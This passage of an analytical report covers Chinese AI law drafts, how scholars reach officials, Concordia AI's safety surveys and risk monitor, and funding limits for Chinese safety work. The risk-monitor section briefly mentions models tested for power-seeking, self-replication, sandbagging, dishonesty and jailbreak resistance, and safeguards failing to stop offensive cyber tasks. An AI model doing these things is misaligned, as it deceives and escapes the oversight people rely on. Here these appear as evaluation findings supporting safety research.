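Under the CASS-led proposal, the state would publish a negative list of AI activities that need a permit, and developers whose work was not on the list would only have to register. The April 2024 version drew this line more clearly to spare the industry excessive compliance costs, according to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024). A new National AI Office would prevent regulators from duplicating each other's work. The group also proposed social responsibility reports and human control requirements for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products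 are built, according to Webster's *Analyzing an expert proposal for China’s artificial intelligence law* (2023).

Permits could apply to development as well as public release, so a negative list could be written to cover powerful models that a laboratory uses only internally. The CAC's current filing system does not cover such models. But the effect would depend almost entirely on the list, and a short one could leave most frontier models subject only to registration.

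The CUPL-led group's draft, available in English from AGORA as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*, sets out a special regime for "critical AI". Its general principles are friendly to industry and call for "inclusive and prudential supervision", a common Chinese phrase for giving new technology some room before regulators intervene.

Chen's group sorts risks mainly by use. It would ban AI that, for example, harms national security, supports terrorism, manipulates minors or carries out unlawful mass surveillance. Its high-risk category includes activities in critical infrastructure, courts, education, employment, finance and healthcare. It also covers systems that could cause systemic risk through abilities such as "social mobilization" or "cross-border diffusion", according to AI Safety in China.

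That last group resembles the CAC's existing test for public chatbots, in which influence over the public is also a factor. Such a test is a poor fit for a model that can write cyberattacks or copy itself but has few users. Besides the basic law, Chen wants separate laws on risk, innovation and AI in the public sector. The risk law could address this problem by setting tests for dangerous capabilities. The basic law is 13 pages long, less than half the length of the CASS-led and CUPL-led drafts, but it does limit how the state itself uses AI.

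### Who pays for harm, and what open-source developers owe

*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, proposes a safe harbour for generative AI, where it can be hard to establish who or what caused a harm. The safe harbour would protect companies from liability if they meet certain conditions. The model law would also protect whistleblowers, which could help regulators learn of dangers inside companies.

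Pan Jingui, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, is sceptical of such protection. In Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), he argued that AI developers cannot claim, as early internet platforms did, that they only carry other people's content, because they choose the training data, design the model and filter its output. The article cited an August 2025 case in which a Shanghai prosecutor found that a company's model would produce degrading images of soldiers on request.

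Pan's argument is stronger for a chatbot the developer still operates than for an open-weight model someone else has modified. In the same article, the lawyer Zeng Lin proposed asking who controls the technology, who profits from it and who could have foreseen the infringement. A developer of open weights has little control after release, but it may well have foreseen the misuse.

The drafters have also tried to encourage open source. Zhou and colleagues would offer incentives for it, as well as tax relief for smaller companies. The CUPL-led group would let developers train models on copyrighted material in most cases. An August 2026 draft regulation from the city of Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, is more detailed. It has a separate chapter on open source and would assess open-source projects by their level of safety risk, according to the news site Hangzhou.com.cn (2026).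 It would also create a liability exemption for open-source data. The city's economic planners wrote the draft to promote the industry, so safety is a secondary aim.

### What became of the national AI law

The State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law among the bills being prepared for the legislature, but the 2025 plan did not. In a commentary quoted by Geopolitechs (2025), Zhang Linghan pointed out that the new plan included only a commitment to advance legislation for the sound development of AI. That wording could cover several narrower laws or amendments.

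In 2026 the signals were mixed:

- In March, the head of the legislature promised more research on AI legislation, as MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026) reported.
- In April, two articles in state media argued that conditions were not ripe for a unified law and that such a law would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology.
- In May, despite its promise of faster work, the State Council left AI off both its list of 14 bills to submit that year and its longer list of bills in preparation, according to China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026).
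- On 31 July, an NDRC spokesman promised to speed up work on the "AI Law" by name, according to IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026).
- On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC called the planned legislation "foundational and comprehensive" and spoke of separate laws alongside it, Caixin reported.

Three days after Wang spoke, the legislature adopted laws on subjects including corruption and Antarctica, but none on AI. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes that no official draft is public. The NDRC's statements are the strongest signs of progress since 2024, but without a draft or a date, they are weak evidence that a law is close.

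Legal scholars disagree about whether the delay is a mistake. Zhou considers the current rules fragmented and poorly enforced, and rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later. In an essay summarised by AI Safety in China, he argued that the State Council should be able to suspend particular high-risk technologies under strict conditions. He acknowledged that the legal community had not agreed that a comprehensive law was needed.

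Zhi Zhenfeng, at the same CASS institute, prefers to regulate one field at a time and pass a unified law later. In Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), he said lawmakers should first understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how the existing rules work. His argument is reasonable for hospitals and banks, which face different risks and already have their own regulators. It works less well for frontier models, because the same model can be used in all these fields and no single industry regulator is responsible for it.

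The interview also reached foreign readers through China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). The English version merged Zhi's answers with those of Dai Xin of Peking University, so readers cannot tell who held which view.

### Routes from scholars to officials

Scholars can reach officials in several ways, some of which leave little trace in public:

- Commissioned studies. The first CASS Model Law came out of one of the academy's "national condition" research projects, as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) shows. The project dealt with ethics reviews of AI, and its researchers ended up proposing a whole law.
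- Advisory committees. In 2019, the science ministry set up an expert committee on AI governance under Xue Lan. It wrote a set of governance principles that year and a code of ethics in 2021.
- Internal reports. Universities and think tanks send short confidential papers to officials, who may write comments on them and pass them on. Outsiders seldom see these papers, so they cannot tell how often they change a decision.
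- Standards groups. TC260 brings research institutes and universities into its drafting, which gives their staff a direct say in the wording.
- Semi-official conferences. The CAC organises the World Internet Conference, which also publishes work by academics. One example is a comparison of AI laws by Sun and Yusufu (2026), in *Global Legislative Developments in AI Governance*, from universities in Wuhan and Xinjiang.

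Officials and state institutes also take part in academic work. A researcher from CAICT joined Zhou, Zhang and other drafters in a 2024 journal symposium, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (AI Law: Necessity and Feasibility). At Fudan, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues listed an expert from the state electronics standards institute among the advisers to their July 2026 report on superintelligence, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*. These contacts let scholars learn what officials might accept before publishing a proposal. That makes influence harder to trace, because a scholar may recommend something an official already wanted.

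### Do officials still listen?

In September 2025, Geopolitechs argued that academics were still debating AI governance intensely but that much of the debate seemed to have little influence on policy. The history of the AI law supports this. The editors of the 2024 symposium described faster AI legislation as the mainstream academic view, but the State Council dropped the bill from its plan the following year. By October 2026, Procuratorate Daily was reporting an early consensus among scholars against a single comprehensive law. On this question, scholars' views seem to have shifted towards the government's at least as much as the reverse.

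In November 2025, about 40 Chinese and foreign experts, led by Zeng Yi and the University of Cambridge's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, published a report through the World Internet Conference. They called for agreement on "uncontrollable risks that could threaten human survival and development" (translation by AI Safety in China). By September 2026, TC260 had added almost the same phrase to its framework.

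The experts' report could plausibly have influenced the framework, though the evidence does not prove that the phrase came from the report. The dates fit, and the CAC was an obvious channel because it organises the conference and guides TC260. But the experts may have borrowed from officials, since TC260 had already made preventing loss of control a principle in version 2.0, two months before their report. The official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI, so senior leaders probably did not drive the experts' interest in it.

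Wang's phrase "foundational and comprehensive" is weaker evidence. In its May plan, the State Council had used only "comprehensive", and Chen's group had published its Basic Law the month before. Wang's outline of a general law with separate laws beneath it also resembles Chen's. However, Wang's word for "foundational" is 基础性, while Chen's title uses 基本 ("basic"), and the May plan already included the separate laws.

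On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued 24 provisions on AI disputes, addressing liability without waiting for lawmakers. According to Qazinform's *China issues first judicial rules for AI-related disputes*, courts should decide most cases by fault unless an existing law provides otherwise, and should consider what precautions the developer took and whether the user could have foreseen the harm. The court also told judges to consider the differences between open and closed models. Mondaq reported that those who provide code modules free of charge may be partly relieved of liability if they have publicly explained the modules' functions and safety risks.

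The CASS-led group had also wanted to favour open-source developers, so the idea may have come from its Model Law. But companies that publish open models would have wanted the same protection, and it is impossible to tell from the overlap alone who persuaded the court. For now, the provisions matter more to developers than any of the four drafts, because judges can already apply them.

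## Concordia AI: the organisation, its reports and its risk monitor

Concordia AI (安远AI) is a Beijing-based social enterprise that, unlike most other organisations in the field, works only on AI safety and governance. Since 2023 it has published surveys of Chinese AI safety, which think tanks and AI companies abroad have used to learn about China. In 2025 it began scoring Chinese and foreign models for dangerous abilities.

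### Founder and staff

Brian Tse founded Concordia AI and still runs it. In *Chinese AI*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said he had started in AI at Tsinghua University about ten years earlier. He then moved to Britain and became a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began at the University of Oxford. There he studied the governance of earlier dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses.

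Around 2019, Tse advised OpenAI on the social effects and release of early language models such as GPT-2. Back in Beijing, he worked with the Beijing Academy of AI on one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution, and he founded Concordia AI around that time. He had also been an investment banker at J.P. Morgan, according to SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025), a profile on a Singapore government website. In 2026, he returned to the question of model release in the guide to open-weight models that he wrote with Z.ai.

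Kwan Yee Ng, whose 2024 talk explained the layers of Chinese AI policy, manages much of Concordia AI's international work. Her profile at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), *Kwan Yee Ng*, lists her as a senior program manager responsible for relations with the United Nations, the global AI summits, unofficial dialogues and research on AI safety in China. She previously worked with Wang Jisi, a professor of international relations at Peking University. She is also a research affiliate of AIGI and a writer for the international scientific report on advanced AI that governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) again lists her as a contributor. Two colleagues, Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad, write most of the newsletter.

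These careers give Concordia AI unusually close links with AI safety researchers in Britain and the United States. Tse co-wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) with 28 others, including Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, the non-profit that tested GLM-5.2. The links help Concordia AI follow foreign methods and reach foreign readers. But when Concordia AI and a Western safety group agree about a risk, they may have learned to look for it from the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups.

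### Advice, partnerships and meetings

Tse described three lines of work in the interview. First, Concordia AI takes part in national standards committees and advises government bodies. Second, it helps AI laboratories and companies write safety frameworks and adopt good practice, as it did with Shanghai AI Laboratory on the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Third, it works internationally, organising forums, attending meetings at the UN and elsewhere, and explaining Asian AI policy to foreign readers.

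The podcast's host asked whether Concordia AI was a Chinese version of FAR.AI, an American safety group that also arranges international meetings. Tse agreed the two had much in common, but said Concordia AI was also closely involved in national policy and standards. This access is probably its greatest advantage over foreign analysts, who must work from finished documents, but sitting on a committee also makes it harder to criticise that committee in public.

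Much of the international work takes place in Singapore, which both Chinese and Western researchers can visit easily. On 3 December 2024, Concordia AI and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation held a closed workshop on safety testing with more than 20 specialists from over six countries. Concordia AI later published a summary of the participants' shared views, without attributing any to individuals, and warned that participants did not necessarily endorse all of it. The summary does not show how many people supported each conclusion.

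Concordia AI has also written a separate report on AI safety in Singapore. According to SGInnovate's *frontier ai safety 2026 evidence risks and road ahead*, the programme of a public event there in early 2026 included Concordia AI's risk monitor, the framework it had written with Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the International AI Safety Report, to which it had contributed.

### What "independent" means here

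Tse calls Concordia AI an independent social enterprise. In *Brian Tse*, the Bush China Foundation calls it a startup and says he has advised some of the world's leading AI firms. A social enterprise usually earns some of its own income and uses it for a public purpose, but the term doesn't specify who its customers are. Concordia AI could charge for advising government bodies and helping companies, or do either for free.

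In the launch post for its risk monitor, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, Concordia AI names no funder and does not list the companies it advises. This is common in the field. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* describes China's independent safety organisations in general as thinly staffed or financially opaque. These omissions matter more for an organisation that publishes safety scores than for one that only holds seminars, because readers cannot check whether a company it scored is also a client.

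Concordia AI can be called independent in the sense that it is not a department of a ministry, a university or an AI developer, but it works closely with such institutions. It is a member of WG9, the standards group that Zhou Bowen chairs, and it co-wrote a framework with the laboratory that Zhou directs. That laboratory is one of Concordia AI's closest partners and also one of the main subjects of its surveys. According to ChinaTalk, the laboratory accounts for about one in ten papers in Concordia AI's database of Chinese safety research.

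Concordia AI is also an advocate. Its stated mission is to advance AI safety worldwide, and Tse wrote an article for Time headlined "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S." He may well be right, but an organisation with this mission is likely to look hard for signs that China and the West agree, and to emphasise them.

### How the annual survey works

Concordia AI published its first State of AI Safety in China report in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit, and Tse shared it with other attendees. Staff then briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including the Brookings Institution, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Google DeepMind and the Tony Blair Institute. Politico covered the report, and Jeffrey Ding recommended it in ChinAI. New editions followed in May 2024, in 2025 and on 14 July 2026. The latest edition comes with an interactive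 website, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

The 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* is a set of 107 slides. Its main parts cover:

- technical safety research;
- international governance, including unofficial dialogues;
- domestic governance;
- the practices of laboratories and industry;
- experts' views on AI risks;
- public opinion.

The research part has the clearest method, because Concordia AI counts papers and research groups using published rules. The other parts depend more on the staff's reading of official documents, speeches and surveys, and are harder to check because an outsider cannot easily tell which speeches the staff read but left out.

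Concordia AI decides what the survey covers based on how general an AI system is and how much harm it could do. In 2024, it included large general-purpose models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and narrow systems with dangerous uses, such as models for bioengineering. It left out older general models, such as GPT-3, and narrow systems it considered low-risk, such as the Go program AlphaGo.

Concordia AI also chose to cover "safety" and leave out most of "security", although the Chinese word anquan means both. It excluded the theft of model weights, data security and the physical protection of AI facilities. It also left out lethal autonomous weapons to concentrate on civilian risks. When a Chinese text was ambiguous, it translated anquan as "safety/security".

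These choices make the survey useful to foreign safety researchers, who mostly want to know about the same risks. They also make it less representative of Chinese AI policy, because data security and content control are a large part of what Chinese officials mean by anquan. The 2024 edition acknowledged that several industry associations had set up AI safety projects mainly about content and data. But a reader who relies only on the survey could easily overestimate how much of the Chinese effort goes into frontier risks.

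### What the surveys found, and how it has held up

In 2024, Concordia AI reported that Chinese researchers had begun to test models for a wider range of dangers. Earlier evaluations had mostly covered toxic language, bias and forbidden content. Shanghai AI Laboratory's SALAD-Bench had more than 200 questions on subjects such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, and psychological manipulation. A group at Tianjin University tested models for self-awareness, power-seeking and willingness to cooperate with other AI systems. Researchers also continued to test for older concerns. FLAMES, another benchmark from the Shanghai laboratory, tested for Chinese values such as harmony.

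Some Chinese companies also worked with foreign competitors. In April 2024, the World Digital Technology Academy, a non-governmental organisation, released two standards for testing the security of generative AI. Employees of the Chinese company Ant Group were the main writers of one, and people from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Baidu and Tencent helped write or review the two standards. The standard for generative AI applications included five tests for "excessive agency", in which a system has more power to act than its task requires.

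Concordia AI saw a "growing convergence of views on AI safety among major powers". Its evidence included China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement with France and plans for official AI talks with the United States. China had also co-sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, with more than 120 other countries. These acts required little of China. The UN resolution passed unanimously, and most of its first sections were about development and the digital divide, while testing and the reporting of misuse came in a later one. The acts show that Chinese diplomats were willing to use the language of AI safety, but not that the major powers agreed on what developers must do.

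Concordia AI's treatment of the national AI law looks too hopeful in hindsight. The 2024 edition called the law "forthcoming" and examined the scholars' drafts for clues to its contents, but more than two years later the government has still not published a draft. Concordia AI was quick to notice the doubts, though, and in her talk later in 2024 Ng said it was unclear how fast the law would progress.

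Its attention to local policy was probably more useful. Ng counted six provincial-level jurisdictions with policies on large models or artificial general intelligence, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. These policies were mainly meant to promote the industry but also had provisions on ethics and safety testing. China often tries out policies locally before adopting them nationally, so local rules can be an early sign of national ones.

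Ng also drew attention to official study materials, which Xi had helped to edit, for the July 2024 meeting of the Party leadership. They grouped AI safety with biological security and natural disasters as a public safety and national security problem, and referred favourably to the EU's AI legislation, the AI safety summits and some American safety standards. She considered the meeting's decision one of the strongest public signs of concern among China's top leaders. Xi's later remarks on human control of AI at the 2026 World AI Conference support her reading.

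In 2024, Concordia AI also expected Chinese safety research to keep improving in relevance and quality, but this is hard to check. The monthly paper count has almost quadrupled since then, but it measures only volume. The number of groups also rose, from 11 in the 2024 edition to about 31 in the 2025 edition, though Concordia AI may have counted them differently. Tse described the 31 as having "published a few papers on AI safety", which could be a looser criterion than the one used for the 2024 list.

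The 2025 figures suggest that the work has spread to more places. In 2024, most of the key groups were in Beijing and Shanghai. A year later, Tse added Hangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong, in that order, after these two larger centres. Hangzhou is home to DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Shenzhen to Huawei and Tencent, so some of the newer research is done near the companies that would have to use it.

Concordia AI has less material on public opinion. In one survey after ChatGPT's release, respondents thought that artificial general intelligence could threaten human existence but still wanted China to develop it, because they believed people could largely control the risk. In another, about 80 per cent of Chinese students agreed that AI would do more good than harm. The Cognitive Revolution quotes Tse as saying that the samples were limited. Students are also a poor guide to the views of other groups,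 such as older factory workers. Tse suggested that people who had seen their country grow rich within a lifetime would naturally be hopeful about new technology. That explanation is plausible, but it would apply to almost any invention.

### What the risk monitor measures

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform with a report on the third quarter of 2025. Concordia described the platform as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. The platform tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

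An outside monitor is useful because Chinese developers publish few safety results and CAICT seldom names the models it tests. Concordia AI reports results separately for each named model family and runs the same tests on Chinese and American models.

The monitor uses existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Some measure what a model can do that might help an attacker or a weapon-maker. The results for 2025 were:

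| Benchmark | What it tests | Result in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful in cyberattacks | Top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyberSecEval2-VulnerabilityExploit | Exploiting software flaws | Top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| CyBench | Capture-the-flag hacking exercises | Top score rose from 25.0 to 40.0 |
| BioLP-Bench | Finding mistakes in biology protocols | Four models did better than human experts |
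| LAB-Bench-CloningScenarios | Planning cloning experiments | Two models did better than human experts |
| LAB-Bench-SeqQA | Understanding DNA and protein sequences | Best model scored 71.5, against 79 for humans |
| WMDP-Chem | Knowledge relevant to chemical weapons | Scores rose slightly |

The cyber results show why it helps to use several tests. By late 2025, the best models scored close to the maximum on knowledge and on exploiting known kinds of flaw, but still failed most of the capture-the-flag exercises. Shanghai AI Laboratory found a similar weakness a few months later.

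Beating an expert on a protocol test isn't enough to make a biological weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. But troubleshooting is one of the things a beginner would most need help with, so a model that can find the mistake in a failed experiment is more worrying than one that can only recite facts about a virus.

Other benchmarks measure how well a model refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks or tells the truth:

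| Benchmark | What it tests | Stronger models | Weaker models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciKnowEval | Refusing harmful biology questions | 40% refused more than 80% of prompts | 35% refused fewer than half |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology questions | 15% refused more than 80% | 35% refused fewer than a fifth |
| SOSBench-Chem | Refusing harmful chemistry questions | 30% refused more than 80% | 25% refused fewer than 40% |
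| StrongReject | Resisting 31 jailbreak methods | 40% scored above 80 | 20% scored below 60 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80 | 30% scored below 50 |

In the two biology tests, 40 per cent of models passed the 80 per cent mark on SciKnowEval, but only 15 per cent did on SOSBench-Bio. A model's safety score in biology must therefore depend a good deal on which tests Concordia AI includes and how it weights them.

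Concordia AI also uses 80 as a rough sign of good performance, which is lenient for the most dangerous subjects. If a model refuses 80 per cent of harmful requests and a user makes ten independent attempts, the user will get at least one answer about 89 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that refuses a question once will often refuse it again when it is reworded, but a persistent user's chance of getting an answer is still much higher than 20 per cent.

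MASK is the only loss-of-control benchmark that Concordia AI discusses in its launch post. Concordia AI calls honesty an early warning sign, because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Honesty is a reasonable but indirect proxy for loss-of-control risk. A chatbot that often lies could still be unable to copy itself or avoid a shutdown, and a very capable agent could answer a questionnaire honestly but break rules to finish a task. Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests of self-replication and deliberate underperformance are closer to the behaviour people fear.

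### From two scores to a risk index

Concordia AI gives each model a Capability Score and a Safety Score, and reports a Risk Index for each of the four areas. The index presumably rises with capability and falls with safety, but the launch post includes neither the formula nor any single model's index, so readers cannot recalculate the results from the post alone.

An invented example shows how much can depend on the formula. Model A scores 90 for capability and 85 for safety, while Model B scores 60 for both. The two formulas below would both be defensible, but neither is Concordia AI's.

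| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | 90 | 60 |
| Safety | 85 | 60 |
| Missing safety (100 minus safety) | 15 | 40 |
| Index if capability is multiplied by missing safety, then divided by 100 | 13.5 | 24 |
| Index if capability and missing safety are averaged | 52.5 | 50 |

Model B comes out almost twice as risky as Model A under multiplication, but slightly less risky under averaging. The choice between them depends on how far good safeguards can make up for dangerous knowledge. Multiplication gives a perfectly protected model a risk of zero, which is hard to accept for an open-weight model because users can remove the protection.

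The published results suggest that safeguards strongly affect a model's score in Concordia AI's index. The GPT and Claude families had stable, low indices in all four areas, although they included some of the most capable models of the time. They were also the only families that consistently scored above 80 for resistance to jailbreaks.

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, uses a simpler method for its own risk ranking. It tests models for six kinds of high-risk behaviour and ranks them by their average score, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Outsiders can easily check an average, but a small improvement in one behaviour fully offsets an equal decline in another, even when one of them is far more dangerous.

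### The first results, in 2025

Concordia AI reported that models released in the previous year had set record highs on the Risk Index in every area. The record had risen by 50 per cent for loss of control, 38 per cent for biology, 31 per cent for cyberattacks and 17 per cent for chemistry.

These figures show what Concordia AI calls the cumulative maximum, the score of the riskiest model released up to a given date. It can never fall. If three successive models scored 20, 26 and 18, the cumulative maximum would be 20, then 26, then 26 again, even though the newest model was the safest. A single badly protected model can therefore set a new high even while most developers improve. The measure still makes sense for catastrophic risks, because an attacker will choose the most helpful model available.

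The results for individual model families were more varied. The risk indices of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in the cyber, biological and chemical areas. The loss-of-control index of xAI's Grok and the biological index of Tencent's Hunyuan increased sharply. The falls at three Chinese developers are good evidence that risk was not rising at every company, and that a developer can lower its index while still releasing new models.

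Reasoning models scored much higher than other models on capability but about the same on safety. Concordia AI added that most of the models on its "Risk Pareto Frontier" were reasoning models. A model is on this frontier if no other model is both more capable and less safe, so the most capable model is always on it, however good its safeguards are. Reasoning models would therefore fill much of the frontier simply because they are the most capable. The similar safety scores are the more important finding, because they mean that safety did not improve along with capability.

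Concordia AI also found that open-weight models generally matched closed ones in capability and safety, except in biology, although the most capable models were mostly closed. The comparison favours open-weight models because refusal and jailbreak tests measure how a model responds to prompts, not how it behaves after someone retrains it to comply. In their later guide with Z.ai, Tse and his co-authors advised testers to check how models behave after such retraining.

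### The 2026 updates

In its report for the first quarter of 2026, published on 29 May, Concordia AI said that safeguards against misuse had improved but safety against loss of control had stagnated. The improvement was notable because refusal rates for harmful chemistry questions had barely changed a year earlier.

The difference makes sense, because a company can collect thousands of questions about toxins or malware, train a model to refuse them and measure its progress every week, while dishonesty can appear in almost any conversation and is harder to define. Shanghai AI Laboratory's finding that small amounts of flawed training data made models dishonest across unrelated subjects supports this explanation. Companies also have a commercial reason to work on refusals first, because a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon causes an immediate scandal.

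Improved safeguards may still be inadequate. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 later in 2026, its safeguards did not stop it from carrying out offensive cyber tasks. Better refusals also help much less with open-weight models, which many Chinese developers release. The stagnant trend is therefore probably the more serious of the two for agents, and the improving trend may overstate progress on open models.

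Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In a post on 12 August, it announced that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold". The increases in the first report had been much smaller, between 17 and 50 per cent over a year.

Part of the increase is probably real, because both Chinese and American models became much better at hacking during the year.

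But the old capability tests left little room for scores to rise that much. A score of 88.0 on WMDP-Cyber can rise by only 14 per cent before it reaches 100, and a score of 91.7 on the exploitation test by only 9 per cent. A perfect score on CyBench would be only two and a half times the best score of 2025. If an index rose severalfold, either safety scores fell, or harder tests let capable models score further above the others, or the formula magnified small differences.

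The multiplication formula can make that last effect strong. If a model's capability stays at 80 while its safety score falls from 90 to 70, its index triples from 8 to 24, even though the model still passes most of the safety tests. A severalfold rise in an index is a good reason to examine a model more closely, but it does not mean that a disaster has become several times more likely.

The best way to separate real change from a change of method would be to run the same older models through both versions of the platform. If a 2025 model has a much higher index under version 2.0, the new method explains at least part of the jump, because the model has not changed. Comparing older models' scores under the earlier version with newer models' scores under version 2.0 cannot separate the two effects.

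A benchmark score that crosses a numerical threshold on the monitor is a warning sign, but it takes a fuller assessment to decide whether the model has crossed a red line in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. The score covers only what the model can do, and to judge a model against the framework's yellow and red lines, testers also have to consider where it runs and who might misuse it.

### Public benchmarks and an adviser who also evaluates

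Because the monitor uses public benchmarks, other researchers can check its results by running the same questions. But developers may also train a model on those questions, either deliberately or because the questions appear in the billions of web pages they collect. The model may then score higher on dangerous knowledge without being more capable, or refuse the published questions but answer similar ones. The first error makes the Risk Index overstate the model's risk and the second makes it understate the risk, so it is hard to correct for them.

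The 2026 International AI Safety Report warned of an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). Ng contributed to that report, so Concordia AI is well aware of the problem. The monitor is more reliable for comparing models on the same tests at the same time than for estimating how dangerous any one of them is.

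Concordia AI's roles could also conflict. It advises companies on safety, helps to write national standards and scores models, including some from companies that it may advise. It could lose a partner by giving a low score. It could also favour the methods it has recommended and score a company well for following them. Auditors in other industries face the same conflict when they sell consulting services to the firms they audit.

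The results so far show no obvious bias towards Chinese companies. Concordia AI rated OpenAI's and Anthropic's models most favourably, and it singled out Tencent for a steep rise in biological risk. It also uses tests that other groups designed, which limits how far it could favour a partner unnoticed. Bias could still enter through the choice of benchmarks and the weight given to each. Concordia AI could remove much of the doubt by publishing those weights, the answers behind each score and a list of the developers that pay it or work with it.

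## Funding, legal status and careers

China has few independent AI safety organisations, partly because of two laws from 2016. The Charity Law covers Chinese charities and the donations they collect, while the Overseas NGO Law covers foreign non-profits and the money they bring into the country. In an October 2026 essay for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino argued that the main obstacle to Chinese safety work is material rather than ideological, writing that independent safety work in China "has basically no money".

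### The Charity Law

China's charitable sector grew quickly after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, but corruption scandals soon damaged public trust in it. The 2016 charity law gave charities a clear legal status and tax incentives. In return, they must register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. The government wanted private money for schools, hospitals and poverty relief, but not charities that acted as independent political organisations. Article 4 of the law puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party. ChinaTalk discusses that wording as part of the 2016 law, while EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) dates it to a 2023 amendment.

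The amended law took effect in September 2024 and requires charities to file their fundraising activities separately. More than 30 projects in fields such as health and education suspended fundraising because their filings had expired, Caixin Global (2025) reported. One was a medical fund that had helped farmers for over 13 years. A new group that studies deceptive AI would face the same paperwork with no such record and a less familiar cause. The rules for foundations may also become stricter. In early 2025 the authorities were making their third attempt to revise them, and some people in the sector feared that the draft would limit the sector's growth, according to Caixin Global.

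### The Overseas NGO Law

A foreign non-profit may run or finance activities in China only if it registers a representative office or files a temporary activity through a Chinese partner. The police oversee this system. Money for a temporary activity must pass through the partner's bank account, and the partner must account for it separately.

The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) says officials have wide discretion to refuse registration and to intervene in an organisation's internal affairs. Chinese social organisations must also report their international contacts and seek approval for foreign donations and joint projects.

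A British foundation that wanted to fund a one-year study in Shanghai on deceptive AI would need a Chinese partner acceptable to the authorities and willing to deal with the police on the foundation's behalf. A large university could probably manage this, but a group of three researchers might decide that the grant was not worth the trouble, even if nobody had forbidden it.

ChinaTalk cites research by Shawn Shieh, of the British charity ODI, which found that in the years after the law many Chinese non-profits went from getting 80 to 90 per cent of their money from abroad to getting 80 to 90 per cent of it at home. His finding is about non-profits in general, and the law was probably not the only cause of the decline in foreign money. A 2025 opinion article in The Diplomat blamed private donors, such as the Open Society Foundations, for choosing to retreat from China. The article was about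 groups that promote human rights and political reform, which the government distrusts far more than AI research.

### Chinese and American giving compared

ChinaTalk set Chinese and American philanthropy side by side:

| | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Donations in 2023 | About $21 billion | $557 billion |
| Share from companies | 77% | 7% |
| Share from individuals | 22% | 67% |
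| Billionaires | 539 | 989 |
| Their combined wealth | $2.2 trillion | $8.4 trillion |

The Chinese figures match those in *Giving China 2024*, by Tsinghua University's Institute for Philanthropy and the data firm Yishan Data. EconoTimes reports that the study estimated donations of money and goods to social organisations and Red Cross bodies at 151 billion yuan. The billionaire counts come from Forbes.

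American billionaires have less than four times the total wealth of Chinese billionaires, but Americans donate about 27 times as much, so a shortage of rich people explains little of the difference. The large share of Chinese donations that comes from companies may matter more for AI safety. A company depends on the government's goodwill, and a technology company has little reason to pay outsiders to find dangers in its own products.

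Health received 37 per cent of Chinese donations, education 25 per cent and scientific research about 10 per cent. The research share was 14.6 billion yuan, or roughly $2 billion, across all branches of science. *Giving China* has no separate figure for AI safety.

Corvino estimates that Western philanthropists give between $250 million and $600 million a year to AI safety. To match that, China would have to devote between 12 and 30 per cent of all its charitable giving for science to AI safety. He predicts that the Western sum will go well beyond $1 billion by next year, after Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. That depends on when the companies list and how much their newly rich shareholders give.

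Some of this money may go to work on China. In May 2026, ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* advertised jobs for grantmakers with a China background at Coefficient Giving, a large American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. But under the Overseas NGO Law, such a funder can support analysts in Washington much more easily than researchers in Beijing. Singapore is another possible base for this work. A small group with a newsletter on Chinese AI asked for seed money on Manifund, a site where donors choose projects to fund, and warned that a delay could make it miss a rare opportunity there.

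### Companies that sell safety

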